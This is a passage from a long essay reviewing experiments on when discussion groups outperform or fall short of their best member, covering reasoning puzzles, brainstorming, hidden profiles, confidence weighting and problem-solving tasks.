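| 24% | 75% |

If the true individual rate was 9 per cent, only 38 groups in 100 should have contained a solver, but about 75 succeeded. Roughly half of the successful groups would then have found an answer that no member would have found alone. If the rate was 20 per cent, the chance of having a solver in the group accounts for nearly all of the groups' success. Groups may also have done better because they spent more time on the problem, since a discussion probably takes longer than a solitary attempt. If the extra thought would have raised an individual's chance from 9 to 24 per cent, five people working separately would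 have matched the groups.

Moshman and Geil explained their result as an exchange of arguments in which the members who understood the problem best convinced the others. But a group can get beyond the baseline only if someone reaches the answer during the discussion. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who have built a theory on such results, described one way this could happen in an interview with ProSocial World (2018). They said that when members hold different parts of the best solution, the group manages to combine them. In the card task, one member might suggest looking for cards that could break the rule, another might see that the 4 can't, and a third might then notice that the 7 can. Lorge and Solomon's students with half a solution each would succeed in the same way.

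Other researchers have also found that people do better on the task after working on it with others. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, replaced the usual discussion with competitive auctions, in which participants' interests could conflict, and found learning effects as large as in ordinary groups. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked Americans, Indians, Japanese, European managers and psychologists of reasoning to estimate how well individuals and groups would do. People in every sample underestimated how much discussion helps, even after hearing the correct answer.

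### Groups in which everyone began wrong

Trouche and colleagues tested every member first, so they didn't have to infer how many groups contained a solver. They gave 98 students at the University of Neuchâtel a different logical problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one?

Most people say it can't be determined whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

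The students answered alone and explained their reasoning, then discussed the problem in groups of three to five. Trouche and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was sound. Of the 87 students in the 22 groups they analysed, 19 (22 per cent) had solved the problem alone. After discussion, 14 groups (64 per cent) had the right answer.

Three of the 22 groups solved the problem even though all their members had started with "cannot be determined". Another 11 groups had at least one member who started with the right answer, and all 11 solved it. The total of 14 is about what the truth-wins formula predicts, 63 per cent for groups of four when 22 per cent of individuals succeed, so on that comparison discussion added nothing. But the formula assumes that chance spreads the initial solvers over about 14 groups, and they happened to fall into only 11.

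These three groups are direct evidence that a discussion can end with an answer that nobody brought to it. However, the discussion also gave every member a second look at the problem. In pilot studies for a related experiment, around 5 per cent of people changed their answer while writing down a justification. If 5 per cent of the students would have found the right answer on a second look alone, about 19 per cent of groups of four would contain such a person. That would be about two of the 11 groups, and three could easily occur by chance. The true figure may be lower, because some people in the pilots may have changed to a wrong answer, and the Neuchâtel students had already written their justifications. A comparison group that tried the problem twice alone would have shown whether the discussion made the difference.

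The same researchers repeated the experiment with 151 French ten-year-olds and three arithmetic problems that each had a tempting wrong answer.

| Problem | Children who solved it alone | Success in groups with a solver | Success in groups without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, adapted from a puzzle about machines making widgets | 7% | 6 of 6 | 1 of 17 |
| B, from a mathematics textbook | 13% | 8 of 9 | 6 of 14 |
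| C, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales | 25% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

Problem B gives the strongest sign that discussion helped, and Problem A gives almost none. Six of 14 groups solved Problem B. If a second try alone explained this, each child would have needed about a 13 per cent chance of solving the problem on that try. That was the success rate of all the children on their first try, and children who have just failed would normally do worse.

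Across adults and children, groups without a solver succeeded in 12 of 48 attempts, and groups with one succeeded in 33 of 39. So a group can find an answer that none of its members had, but it's much more likely to succeed if a member already has the answer at the start.

### Argument or confidence

A group may accept a member's right answer because the argument is good or because that member sounds sure. Confidence has some influence. In an earlier study reviewed by Trouche and colleagues, pairs worked on easy mathematics problems. The more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and 7 of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

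To separate the two explanations, Trouche and colleagues gave 42 students in Paris three short problems to answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though the tempting answer is 10. After each answer, the student read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no tone of voice and no phrases such as "it's obvious".

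Students who had the wrong answer changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases after reading an argument for the right one, while students who had the right answer did not change their minds in any of the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one. An online experiment with the Linda problem had similar results. Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading one argument, and 62 of those could then justify the right answer. None of the 19 people who had already solved the problem changed their answer.

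Among people with the wrong answer, the more confident half were no harder to persuade than the rest. The wording of the argument alone did not seem to persuade people. When the researchers changed the question so that the same argument no longer held, only one of 26 people who had answered correctly accepted it.

A speaker's confidence has more chance to matter face to face. But all 11 Neuchâtel groups that started with a solver settled on the right answer, including 4 in which someone who was wrong had been more confident. Trouche and colleagues excluded a twelfth group, which had a solver but settled on "cannot be determined" because a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried. If that group is counted as a failure, 11 of 12 groups succeeded.

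On the stamp collector's problem, by contrast, confident children with the wrong answer often prevailed over classmates who had solved it. Those who solved it had added and subtracted the amounts in turn, so they understood what they were doing. Trouche and colleagues had looked for problems on which arguments were most likely to succeed, so their results show what people can do with a clear argument. Conditions in most meetings will be less favourable.

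Argument seems to matter in larger groups too. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when members could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

### The argumentative theory of reasoning

Mercier and Sperber's 2011 argumentative theory explains why people who reason badly alone might do well together. They propose that reasoning evolved mainly for producing arguments to convince others and judging the arguments others make. Someone who wants to win an argument has little incentive to look for flaws in their own case. But a listener who accepts bad arguments will be misled, so people should be more critical of other people's arguments than of their own.

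This would explain the card task. A person working alone picks the cards that come to mind and finds reasons for the choice, while in a group other people examine those reasons. In a 2016 review, Mercier argued that the more a group's members disagree, the more they evaluate arguments rather than just produce them, and the better the outcome. He and Sperber also claim in *Reasoning as a social competence* that groups sometimes do better than any of their members, with the card task as their example.

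Some philosophers accept that people reason best together but dispute this evolutionary account of why. They hold that reasoning evolved to improve people's beliefs and decisions, and that it does this in groups. Both accounts predict that groups will do better at the card task, so we can't tell from its results which is right. The results would also fit a much simpler explanation, that recognising a solution is generally easier than finding one.

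Critics can also point out that deliberation sometimes pushes groups towards more extreme views, and that reviews of its effects have found mixed results. A 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper found that people judge arguments more favourably when they like the conclusion. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument they used was simple enough to persuade people before they began to think of replies.

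Defenders of the theory answer that discussion helps only under certain conditions. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, members need common incentives and something to disagree about. This answer is reasonable if the defenders name the conditions before seeing the results. But Maciejovsky and Budescu's auctions cast doubt on the need for common incentives. And if discussion works because members disagree, the theory gives least reason to expect success when they all begin with the same wrong answer, as they did in the three Neuchâtel groups.

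### Estimates that no member made

When the answer is a number, a group can easily arrive at one that no member had. Suppose four people guess the height of the Eiffel Tower at 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres. If they drop the highest and lowest guesses and average the other two, they get 350 metres. That is within 30 metres of the true height, while the best individual guess was more than 120 metres out. The group's answer is closer because the errors partly cancelled, not because anyone worked out anything about the tower.

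Discussion deserves credit only if it produces a more accurate answer than averaging people's individual answers. *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a live crowd of 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

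The tower example comes from *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. They put 500 people into text chatrooms in groups of four. The groups' agreed estimates had an average error of 0.72 on the study's scale, compared with 1.18 for the average of the members' initial guesses.

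The chat records showed that some groups mostly combined their initial numbers, while others split the question into parts, as the physicist Enrico Fermi was famous for doing. A group might, for example, compare the tower to a 100-storey building and allow 3.5 metres per storey. Groups that relied more on this method tended to make smaller errors, but the correlation was 0.20, so the method accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation.

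A second experiment tested whether the method caused the improvement. Thirty groups watched a short video with instructions to break the questions into parts, and another 30 watched one with instructions to share and combine their initial guesses. The groups that broke the questions into parts did better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A rank-based test just reached statistical significance, but the confidence interval for the effect size ran from slightly below zero to 0.61. The psychologist Tom Stafford, who admires the research, points out in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* that 30 groups per condition are too few for a well-powered study. Because the comparison groups also had instructions, the experiment doesn't show that the method beats unguided discussion.

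On average, groups using the method beat 73 per cent of their members' initial estimates, and groups not using it beat 63 per cent. The figure would be 100 per cent if every group had beaten its best member, so these groups often failed to do so.

The third experiment tested whether people need a group to benefit from the method. Eighty people used it in groups of four, and eighty used it alone, writing out their reasoning in a chat window. Both improved more on the questions they had worked through than on those they hadn't, but the extra improvement was 0.45 for people in groups and 0.17 for people working alone. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski, 2024) also proposes the method as a way for one person to make better estimates.

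Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues suggest that group members corrected one another's assumptions. Phrases such as "too much" and "too little" appeared more often in groups than in solitary reasoning, and were followed by smaller errors. However, they mainly compared the final estimates of people who had talked to three others with those of people who had talked to nobody. Four people who pooled their guesses about the height of a storey would gain some accuracy even if they didn't correct one another. Isolating the effect of discussion would require a comparison with the combined estimates of four people who each used the method alone.

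Factored cognition also relies on breaking a question into parts, but everyone in these chatrooms could see the whole question and all its parts. According to ScienceAlert, the researchers caution that they tested only numerical estimates.

### What members can do afterwards

After a group solves a problem that was beyond its members, they may be able to solve similar problems alone. Psychologists call this *group-to-individual transfer*. Laughlin's students were better at solving letters-to-numbers problems by themselves after doing just one in a group, and other researchers have found similar gains on reasoning problems and estimates.

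After their discussion, the Neuchâtel students each solved two new versions of the problem about Linda. The correct answer to one was "cannot be determined", so they couldn't get both right by always answering yes. Of the 87 students, 34 (39 per cent) got both right, compared with the 22 per cent who had solved the original alone. Among the 55 whose groups had found the answer, 31 got both right. The other 24 had agreed to a correct answer without learning to apply the reasoning reliably.

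The French children learned about as much from one another as from an adult. On the three problems, 44 to 63 per cent of those whose group included the right answer could later solve a new version, compared with 55 to 57 per cent after an explanation from the experimenter.

A single discussion may be enough to improve people's estimates. *How Much Group is Necessary?* (Stern, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) compared people who met once, people who kept meeting and people who never met. Those who met once kept their improvement and did about as well as those who kept meeting. They had mainly learned which values are plausible. For example, someone who guesses that New York has 200 million inhabitants can learn from one remark that the whole United States has about 320 million.

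In an earlier experiment by Schultze and others, in which groups estimated distances between European capitals, the weaker members became more accurate, but the best members' accuracy did not change. We would expect this if groups pass on what their best member already knows. If a group had discovered something new to all its members, its best member should have improved too.

In *Cognitive synergy in groups and group-to-individual transfer of decision-making competencies*, Curşeu, Meslec and colleagues (2015) gave 148 students at a Dutch university ten decision problems to solve alone, then the same ten to solve in 38 established groups, then ten different ones to solve alone. Seven of the 38 groups scored higher than their best member. From the first solo set to the second, students improved more if their group had outscored its members' average or its best member, and weaker members improved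 more than strong ones.

Luck could produce both patterns. The correlation between students' two individual scores was only 0.28, so much of the variation in the first score was probably due to chance. Students who had been unlucky on the first test would tend to improve on the second whatever happened in between. Their groups would also be more likely to beat their members' first scores, and so to be counted as successful.

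A student who can solve a new version of the problem alone after a short discussion already had the ability to understand and use the solution, and lacked only the idea. In that sense the problem was within the student's reach, though the student might not have found the idea alone. Most people can learn to use a proof that they would never have discovered, and the children in France learned just as readily from an adult who already knew the answers.

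Discussion is much less likely to help when no member has a concept that the problem requires. In a study by Levin and Druyan, which Trouche and colleagues discuss, 13-year-olds had to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed, an idea they had probably never met. They did worse after talking it over. Trouche and colleagues think there may have been sensible arguments for the wrong answer, given what the children knew. They also think that people who have never heard of Bayes' theorem can't be expected to discover it in a discussion.

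## Why do groups often fall short of their best member?

A group that lacks a necessary concept will probably miss the answer whatever it does, but many groups fail even though their members have everything they need. Researchers have studied four causes of this process loss separately. Members have to wait for one another to speak, they don't mention facts that only they know, they give weak opinions too much weight, and they can't tell which of them is best. A better procedure can reduce some of these losses, but the brainstorming experiments show why it may not lift the group above what its members could do separately.

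### Waiting for a turn to speak

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. His rules tell people to produce as many ideas as they can, however wild, to build on one another's suggestions and to criticise nothing. A year later, Taylor, Berry and Block compared groups of four with "nominal groups", sets of four people who had brainstormed separately. After duplicates were removed, the nominal groups had nearly twice as many ideas. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, listed 22 such comparisons. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other 4, all with pairs, found no difference. These studies compare real groups with the combined output of everyone in a nominal group, which is a much higher standard than the output of its best member.

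Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations. Group members might leave the work to others, since nobody will know who contributed what. They might keep quiet because they fear what the others will think. Or they might lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time, which psychologists call *production blocking*.

To test the first explanation, Diehl and Stroebe asked 48 German schoolboys for ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. They told half the boys that their individual output would count, and the other half that only the combined output of four people would. Individual assessment raised the output of interacting groups from 24 ideas to 32, and that of nominal groups from 65 to 84. Accountability made people work harder, but the gap between the two kinds of group remained. Judges also rated the ideas for originality and feasibility, and nominal groups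 averaged 9.5 good ideas against 2.5 for interacting groups.

Fear of judgement also reduced output. Students working alone averaged 47 ideas on a topic in normal conditions, but only 26 when they believed that judges were listening or that other students would see a recording. If this fear explains why groups do badly, adding judges should hurt groups less than individuals, because group members are already afraid. In a third experiment, the threat of evaluation cut the output of nominal groups from 92 ideas to 72 and that of interacting groups from 44 to 38. The drop was smaller for interacting groups, as predicted, but with only 16 sets of four people the difference could easily be due to chance.

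The fourth experiment tested blocking directly. People in a real group can't all talk at once, so Diehl and Stroebe imposed turn-taking on people in separate rooms. Each of four people had a microphone and a panel of lights that showed who was speaking. In two conditions, they could speak only when nobody else's light was on. In a third, the lights worked the same way, but the experimenters told everyone to ignore them.

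| Condition | Average number of different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Ordinary group around a table | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing one another | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing one another | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights on but no turns | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106 |

Taking turns cut the number of ideas by more than half, even when people could not hear anyone else. Each condition had only three sets of four people, but the difference between taking turns and speaking freely was far too large to be due to chance. The smaller differences among the three turn-taking conditions were not significant.

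It is less clear why waiting does so much harm. The groups around a table didn't run out of time, since talk filled only 73 per cent of the session. Distraction by other people's ideas can't be the main reason either, because people who took turns without hearing anyone did about as badly. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, so someone waiting to speak can't develop new ones. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, likewise proposed that the delay before expressing an idea disrupts the thinking that would have led to more.

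A 1991 meta-analysis confirmed that interacting groups produce fewer and poorer ideas than nominal ones, but it favoured social explanations over blocking. The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down. It was also greater when groups were compared with people working alone than with people working separately in the same room. Two of these findings fit blocking just as well, because waits are longer in larger groups and people who write don't have to wait. The effect of the experimenter's presence is harder to explain this way. But the experiments in a meta-analysis differ in many ways at once, so comparing them provides weaker evidence about causes than an experiment in which changing one rule halved the output.

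This loss is easy to avoid. Diehl and Stroebe recommended that people first develop their ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. But when they later reviewed methods for overcoming blocking, even the most successful had raised group members only to the level they would have reached by working alone. The experiment with the lights didn't support Osborn's hope that people would inspire one another either, since those who heard the others' ideas produced no more than those who didn't.

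### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose three interviewers have to choose between two applicants, Hall and Price. Price has three strengths, all listed in his application. Hall has six, but they came up in separate interviews, so each interviewer knows of only two. All the strengths are equally important.

| | Hall's strengths | Price's strengths |
|---|---|---|
| First interviewer knows | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
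| Second interviewer knows | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Third interviewer knows | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| All three together know | 1 to 6 | 1, 2, 3 |

Suppose three interviewers are choosing between two candidates, Price and Hall. Each interviewer knows three points in favour of Price and two in favour of Hall, so all three prefer Price. Together, they know enough to see that Hall is better. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because members can see the best option only when they combine what each of them alone knows. A group that solves one reaches a conclusion that none of its members had good reason to reach alone.

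Discussion often fails to reveal the hidden profile because members don't mention everything they know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) pointed out that a fact known to everyone has more chances to come up. If each interviewer has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one of them has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact known to all three has a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³). On average, the discussion will cover two of Price's three strengths and 1.8 of Hall's six, so the applicants will sound about equally good.

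An interviewer who counted carefully could still get the right answer. Each interviewer starts out knowing two of Hall's strengths and hears an average of 1.2 of the other four, so each knows an average of 3.2, compared with three for Price. But Stasser and Titus argued that people also tend to recall and mention facts that support the option they already prefer. If the interviewers mention Price's strengths 40 per cent of the time and Hall's 20 per cent, each ends up knowing an average of 2.8 of Hall's strengths, which is fewer than Price's three.

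Stasser and Titus tested their argument with students who chose one of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. All three had four bad points. In one condition, everybody read the full profiles, and 67 per cent preferred A before discussion. In the others, each student read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones. The four members of a group still had all the information between them, because each knew a different two of A's good points.

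Among the groups whose members had read everything, 83 per cent chose A. Among the 38 groups that needed to pool their information, only 18 per cent did. Discussion didn't move members of these groups towards the right choice, as 23 per cent preferred A beforehand and about 19 per cent afterwards. After the discussion, they remembered more good points about the winning candidate, but everyone had known most of these from the start.

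These groups fell far below the truth-wins baseline. If 23 per cent of individuals prefer A, about 65 per cent of random groups of four should contain at least one person who does, but only 18 per cent of the groups chose A. All seven groups that did had started with two or more supporters of A. By the same calculation, 23 per cent of groups should start with that many, which is close to the share that chose A. The groups behaved much like Laughlin's groups on vocabulary questions, where one correct member was usually not enough. Lone supporters of A were poorly placed to persuade the others because they knew no more of A's good points than the others did.

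Later experiments have mostly agreed. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information. A success rate of 80 per cent would fall to about 33 per cent if "eight times" refers to the odds, as is usual in a meta-analysis, or to 10 per cent if it refers to the rates themselves. Larger groups typically talked for longer and spent a greater share of the discussion on what everyone already knew.

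Groups should do better if members mention more of what only they know. In an experiment reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about facts they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Yet groups can still fail when their members share all the relevant information. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people partial information about a personnel decision and then had them read the record of a discussion in which all the facts came out. Even without the pressures of a real group, people hardly ever solved the hidden profile. They had formed a preference from their partial information and judged the new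 facts in light of it. Other experiments on this effect suggest that almost half of groups would still fail if they exchanged all the relevant information and had no trouble coordinating.

Motivation doesn't solve the problem either. In an experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, members had the same goals and were paid for good decisions, but their groups still chose the inferior option most of the time. Having a devil's advocate argue against the preferred option may work better. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the best option is harder to see. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that members may also overlook fewer facts if they believe the problem has a demonstrably correct answer.

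A better procedure can therefore reduce this loss, but discussion alone rarely removes it. The simplest remedy in the student election was to let everyone read the full profiles before forming an opinion. That also removes much of the reason for having a group, because two thirds of the students who did so picked the best candidate by themselves. The members of the other groups lacked information that one person with enough time could have read. If there is too much material for one person, somebody still has to combine it, and these experiments show how badly an ordinary discussion can do that.

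### Giving a weak partner too much weight

When two people see the same thing but disagree about it, they have to decide whose judgement to trust. Bahador Bahrami and colleagues studied this in 2010 with pairs of people looking for a faint visual signal. According to *Joint perceptual decision-making*, the partners sat in a dark room, each at their own screen, and saw two displays for 85 milliseconds each. Both displays contained six striped patches, and in one display a single patch had slightly higher contrast. Each partner privately chose which display contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked for as long as they liked and gave a joint answer.

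The researchers measured *sensitivity*, or how steeply a person's choices change as the difference in contrast grows. Someone with high sensitivity can reliably detect small differences. According to *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, the pairs' joint decisions were significantly more sensitive than the better partner's.

Bahrami and colleagues explained the gain with a model in which partners share how confident they are. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* illustrates it with two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. Each umpire's impression is the true position of the foot plus some random error. The model works like this:

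1. Let *d* be the true difference, and let each person's impression *x* vary around *d* with standard deviation σ. A person's sensitivity is then *s* = 1/σ, apart from a constant.
2. Each person's confidence is the impression divided by their own typical error, *x*/σ. It is positive for one answer and negative for the other. Its average is *d* × *s*, and its standard deviation is always 1.
3. The pair adds the two confidences and chooses according to the sign of the total. The total has an average of *d* × (*s*₁ + *s*₂). Its standard deviation is √2, because independent errors partly cancel.
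4. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives the pair's sensitivity:

s(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2

Let *s*₁ be the stronger partner's sensitivity and *s*₂ the weaker partner's. The pair does better than the stronger partner alone if (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 is greater than *s*₁. This means that *s*₂ must be greater than (√2 − 1) × *s*₁, or about 41 per cent of the stronger partner's sensitivity.

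If the partners have sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.8, the pair's sensitivity is 1.8/√2, or 1.27, and both do better working together. If they have sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.3, the pair's is 1.3/√2, or 0.92, and the stronger partner would do better alone. On a signal that the stronger partner gets right 84 per cent of the time, the first pair would be right 90 per cent of the time and the second 82 per cent. The results fit this pattern, since similar partners gained from collaborating and very dissimilar ones lost.

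A weak partner can do harm because, in the model, each person's confidence is relative to their own errors. Someone with poor eyesight feels sure about as often because of a random error as because of a real signal, but the pair gives that confidence the same weight as the better partner's. The pair would do better to multiply each person's confidence by that person's sensitivity before adding. Their joint sensitivity would then be √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never lower than the better partner's. This would hardly improve the first pair's sensitivity, at 1.28, but would raise the second pair's to 1.04, turning the loss into a small gain.

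In 2012, the psychologist Asher Koriat tested whether partners needed to talk. He paired up people who had never met and, on each trial, took the answer of whoever had been more confident. These artificial pairs also beat their better member, as the model of Bahrami and colleagues predicts. The model adds the two partners' confidences, counting confidence in one answer as positive and in the other as negative. When the partners disagree, the total has the sign of the larger confidence, so the model always chooses the more confident person's answer. In this task, then, discussion helps by letting people compare their confidence, and an organiser could get the same benefit by collecting confidence ratings instead.

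Koriat also found an exception on questions that most people get wrong. The more confident person is usually wrong on these too, and following that person did worse than relying on the better individual. Confidence reflects how many other people share an answer more than whether it is correct. It also misled the French children on the stamp collector's problem.

The model also requires people to judge and express their confidence accurately, which they may not do. *Does interaction matter?* used a version of the task in which partners marked their confidence on a bar before seeing each other's marks. The bar gave them a common scale, but a cautious expert may still mark lower confidence than a bold beginner.

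People do little to correct for differences in ability. In 2015, Ali Mahmoodi and colleagues reported experiments with pairs in Denmark, Iran and China who worked on a similar visual task. Partners gave their own and each other's opinions nearly equal weight, however much their abilities differed. The better partners trusted the worse ones too much, and the worse ones trusted the better ones too little. They did so even when the researchers told them how well each was doing, or paid them for being right together.

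Someone outside the pair could remove this loss by recording how often each partner is right and weighting their answers accordingly, or by letting the stronger partner decide alone when the gap is very large. Both methods require a series of earlier cases with known answers, because without them nobody can tell whether the more confident partner is also the more accurate one.

Pairs that beat both partners in this task do so over many trials. On any single trial, at least one partner had already given the joint answer, because there are only two options and the partners talk only when they disagree. Even a strong group advantage here therefore comes from choosing well which partner to believe, and doesn't mean that the pair saw something neither partner saw.

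### Finding the best member

A group that could identify its best member could at least match that person by adopting their answer. Meslec and colleagues tested whether telling groups to do this would help, in the Romanian experiment on surviving a plane crash and in a second experiment in the Netherlands.

In Romania, some groups were told to identify their most capable member and try to improve on that person's ranking. Others were told to agree on the position of each item. The remaining groups received the same two ideas indirectly. They read a story, then spent 15 minutes devising their own rule. One story described ants that strengthen the trail of whichever ant has found food, and the other described bees choosing a nest site together.

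Telling groups to find their best member did not work. The 12 groups given this instruction finished on average 6.2 points behind their best member and 2.3 points behind their average member. The groups given the story about ants finished 3.7 points behind their best member. With so few groups, none of the differences between the rules or between the ways of conveying them was statistically significant.

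In the Dutch experiment, 333 students in 79 groups did a similar exercise, ranking 15 items for a crashed space crew's journey across the Moon.

| What the group had to do | Groups | Average score relative to the best member |
|---|---|---|
| Decide however it liked | 21 | −2.5 |
| Devise its own rule for beating its best member | 21 | −1.4 |
| Agree on every item together | 18 | +1.4 |
| Devise a rule after reading about the ants | 19 | +3.1 |

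The groups that read about the ants did best, and significantly better than both kinds of group that chose their own method without reading a story. Meslec and colleagues conclude that groups gain most when they find their best member and build on that person's work. The evidence for this is thin. A test for any difference among all four conditions was not statistically significant. Scores varied so much between groups that an average lead of 3.1 points over the best member would arise by chance about one time in five if there were no real lead. The averages also don't show how many groups beat their best member.

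Finding the best member may not have been what helped, either. The groups that had to agree on every item did nearly as well, although their instructions had nothing to do with finding an expert. The Dutch experiment had no groups that were told directly to find their best member. Including such groups might have separated the effect of the rule from that of the story. Meslec and colleagues measured only the rankings, so nobody knows whether the groups that read about the ants had chosen the right person.

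Groups can't always identify their best member, because part of a top scorer's lead is luck, as it was for the students in Hamburg. Lasting ability shows up in a record of past results, which groups of students meeting for a single exercise don't have. On a survival exercise, a member with the right order also can't prove it, because the standard is an expert's ranking.

An organiser without such records faces the same difficulty as the group. Choosing a member at random would give the average member's score, and even the Dutch groups that decided however they liked scored 7.6 points higher than that.

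## On how many kinds of task do groups beat the best individual?

In experiments, groups of three beat the best of three individuals at breaking codes, but groups of four produced fewer ideas than four people working separately. Most of these experiments used a single task, with its own participants, scoring and time limit, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. Researchers have since either made a single task harder step by step, keeping everything else the same, or given many different tasks to people recruited in the same way.

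### Assigning students to rooms

Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, used the first design. Their participants had to assign students to dormitory rooms. Each student values each room differently, and the aim is to make the total value as high as possible while meeting constraints. For example, some pairs of students may refuse to share a room, or may have to be neighbours.

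An easy problem had six students, four rooms and two constraints, while a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints. Without the constraints, there are 4,096 ways to put six students in four rooms, and about 18 quadrillion ways to put 18 students in eight. The researchers ranked the problems by how much work a standard optimisation program needed to find the best assignment.

In the first phase, 1,200 people solved five easy or moderately hard problems alone. In the second, 828 of them returned to solve five new problems, ranging from very easy to very hard, with ten minutes for each. The researchers randomly assigned 591 to groups of three and 237 to work alone. Group members could send one another text messages and could all move students at the same time.

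In the first phase, the researchers measured how well each person worked alone. They formed nominal groups of three from the people who worked alone in the second phase, and used the first-phase results to pick the best member of each group. An employer also has to choose someone before seeing them do the job. Choosing in advance also removes most of the luck that inflates the score of a best member picked afterwards.

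### Quality, speed and efficiency

"Best" could mean three things here. Almaatouq and colleagues measured a solution's quality by its score, as a percentage of the highest possible. They measured speed by the time taken, and *efficiency* by dividing the score by the time.

| Measure | Groups of three compared with the best individual on that measure |
|---|---|
| Quality | Slightly worse overall |
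| Speed | Slower on simple problems, about as fast on the hardest |
| Efficiency | Worse on simple problems, better on the hardest |

The groups' solutions were better than a random individual's at every level of difficulty, but slightly worse than those of the individual with the highest earlier score. The latter difference was about 0.08 standard deviations and only just statistically significant. The groups therefore had a weak advantage in quality, and their only strong advantage was in efficiency on hard problems.

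The measure of efficiency, points per minute, gives a lot of weight to speed. Participants scored about 95 per cent in two minutes on the easiest problem and 85 per cent in six minutes on the hardest, so their times varied far more than their scores. Suppose one person reaches 88 per cent in six minutes and a group reaches 84 per cent in five. The group's solution is worse, but the group counts as 15 per cent more efficient because it scores 16.8 points a minute and the person scores 14.7.

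The measure also counts elapsed time, regardless of how many people are working. Three people who spend five minutes together use 15 minutes of labour, so the group in this example earns 5.6 points per minute of labour, far fewer than the individual. To match one person per minute of labour, a group would have to be about three times as fast, but the real groups were only about as fast as the fastest individual. Their efficiency would matter most in an emergency, when people need a workable plan soon and have staff to spare.

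### Where the groups gained and lost time

Because the software recorded the time of every move, Almaatouq and colleagues could divide each attempt into four stages.

| Stage | Groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|
| From the start to the first solution | Faster at every level of difficulty |
| From the first solution to the best one | Slower than the fastest individuals on the easiest problem, faster on the hardest |
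| From the best solution to the last one | Slower at every level |
| From the last solution to submitting it | Slower at every level |

Groups kept exploring after they had found their best solution, and then took longer to agree that they had finished. These delays were about the same on easy and hard problems. The time groups saved in reaching their best solution grew with difficulty, and on the hardest problems it outweighed the delays. The researchers suggest giving one member the authority to decide when to stop.

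About 14 per cent of the time, groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6 per cent for the highest-scoring individuals. A button that saved the best solution so far would prevent this, but it would only bring groups roughly level with those individuals, because the groups' best solutions were no better than the individuals' own.

That is surprising, because the groups tried more assignments and more varied ones. But every move counted as a new assignment, so three people moving students at once would produce more assignments even if none of them had a better idea of where to look. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that the top scorers could judge an assignment in their heads and so needed to try fewer, but they had no way to test this.

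### Pairs looking at wildlife photographs

Group members working on the room problems could all act at once. Many joint decisions don't allow that, and coordination can then take much more effort. Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2023), in *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, studied this by asking 195 people to classify photographs from motion-triggered cameras in Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. For each photograph, participants had to say whether it showed any animals, how many there were, what they were doing, whether any were young, and which of 52 options described the species.

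Everybody first practised alone for 30 minutes. Some saw mostly antelopes, which are hard to tell apart, while others saw a wider range of animals that are easier to distinguish. They then spent 45 minutes classifying antelopes, either alone or in pairs who had to agree on each answer. Nobody received feedback.

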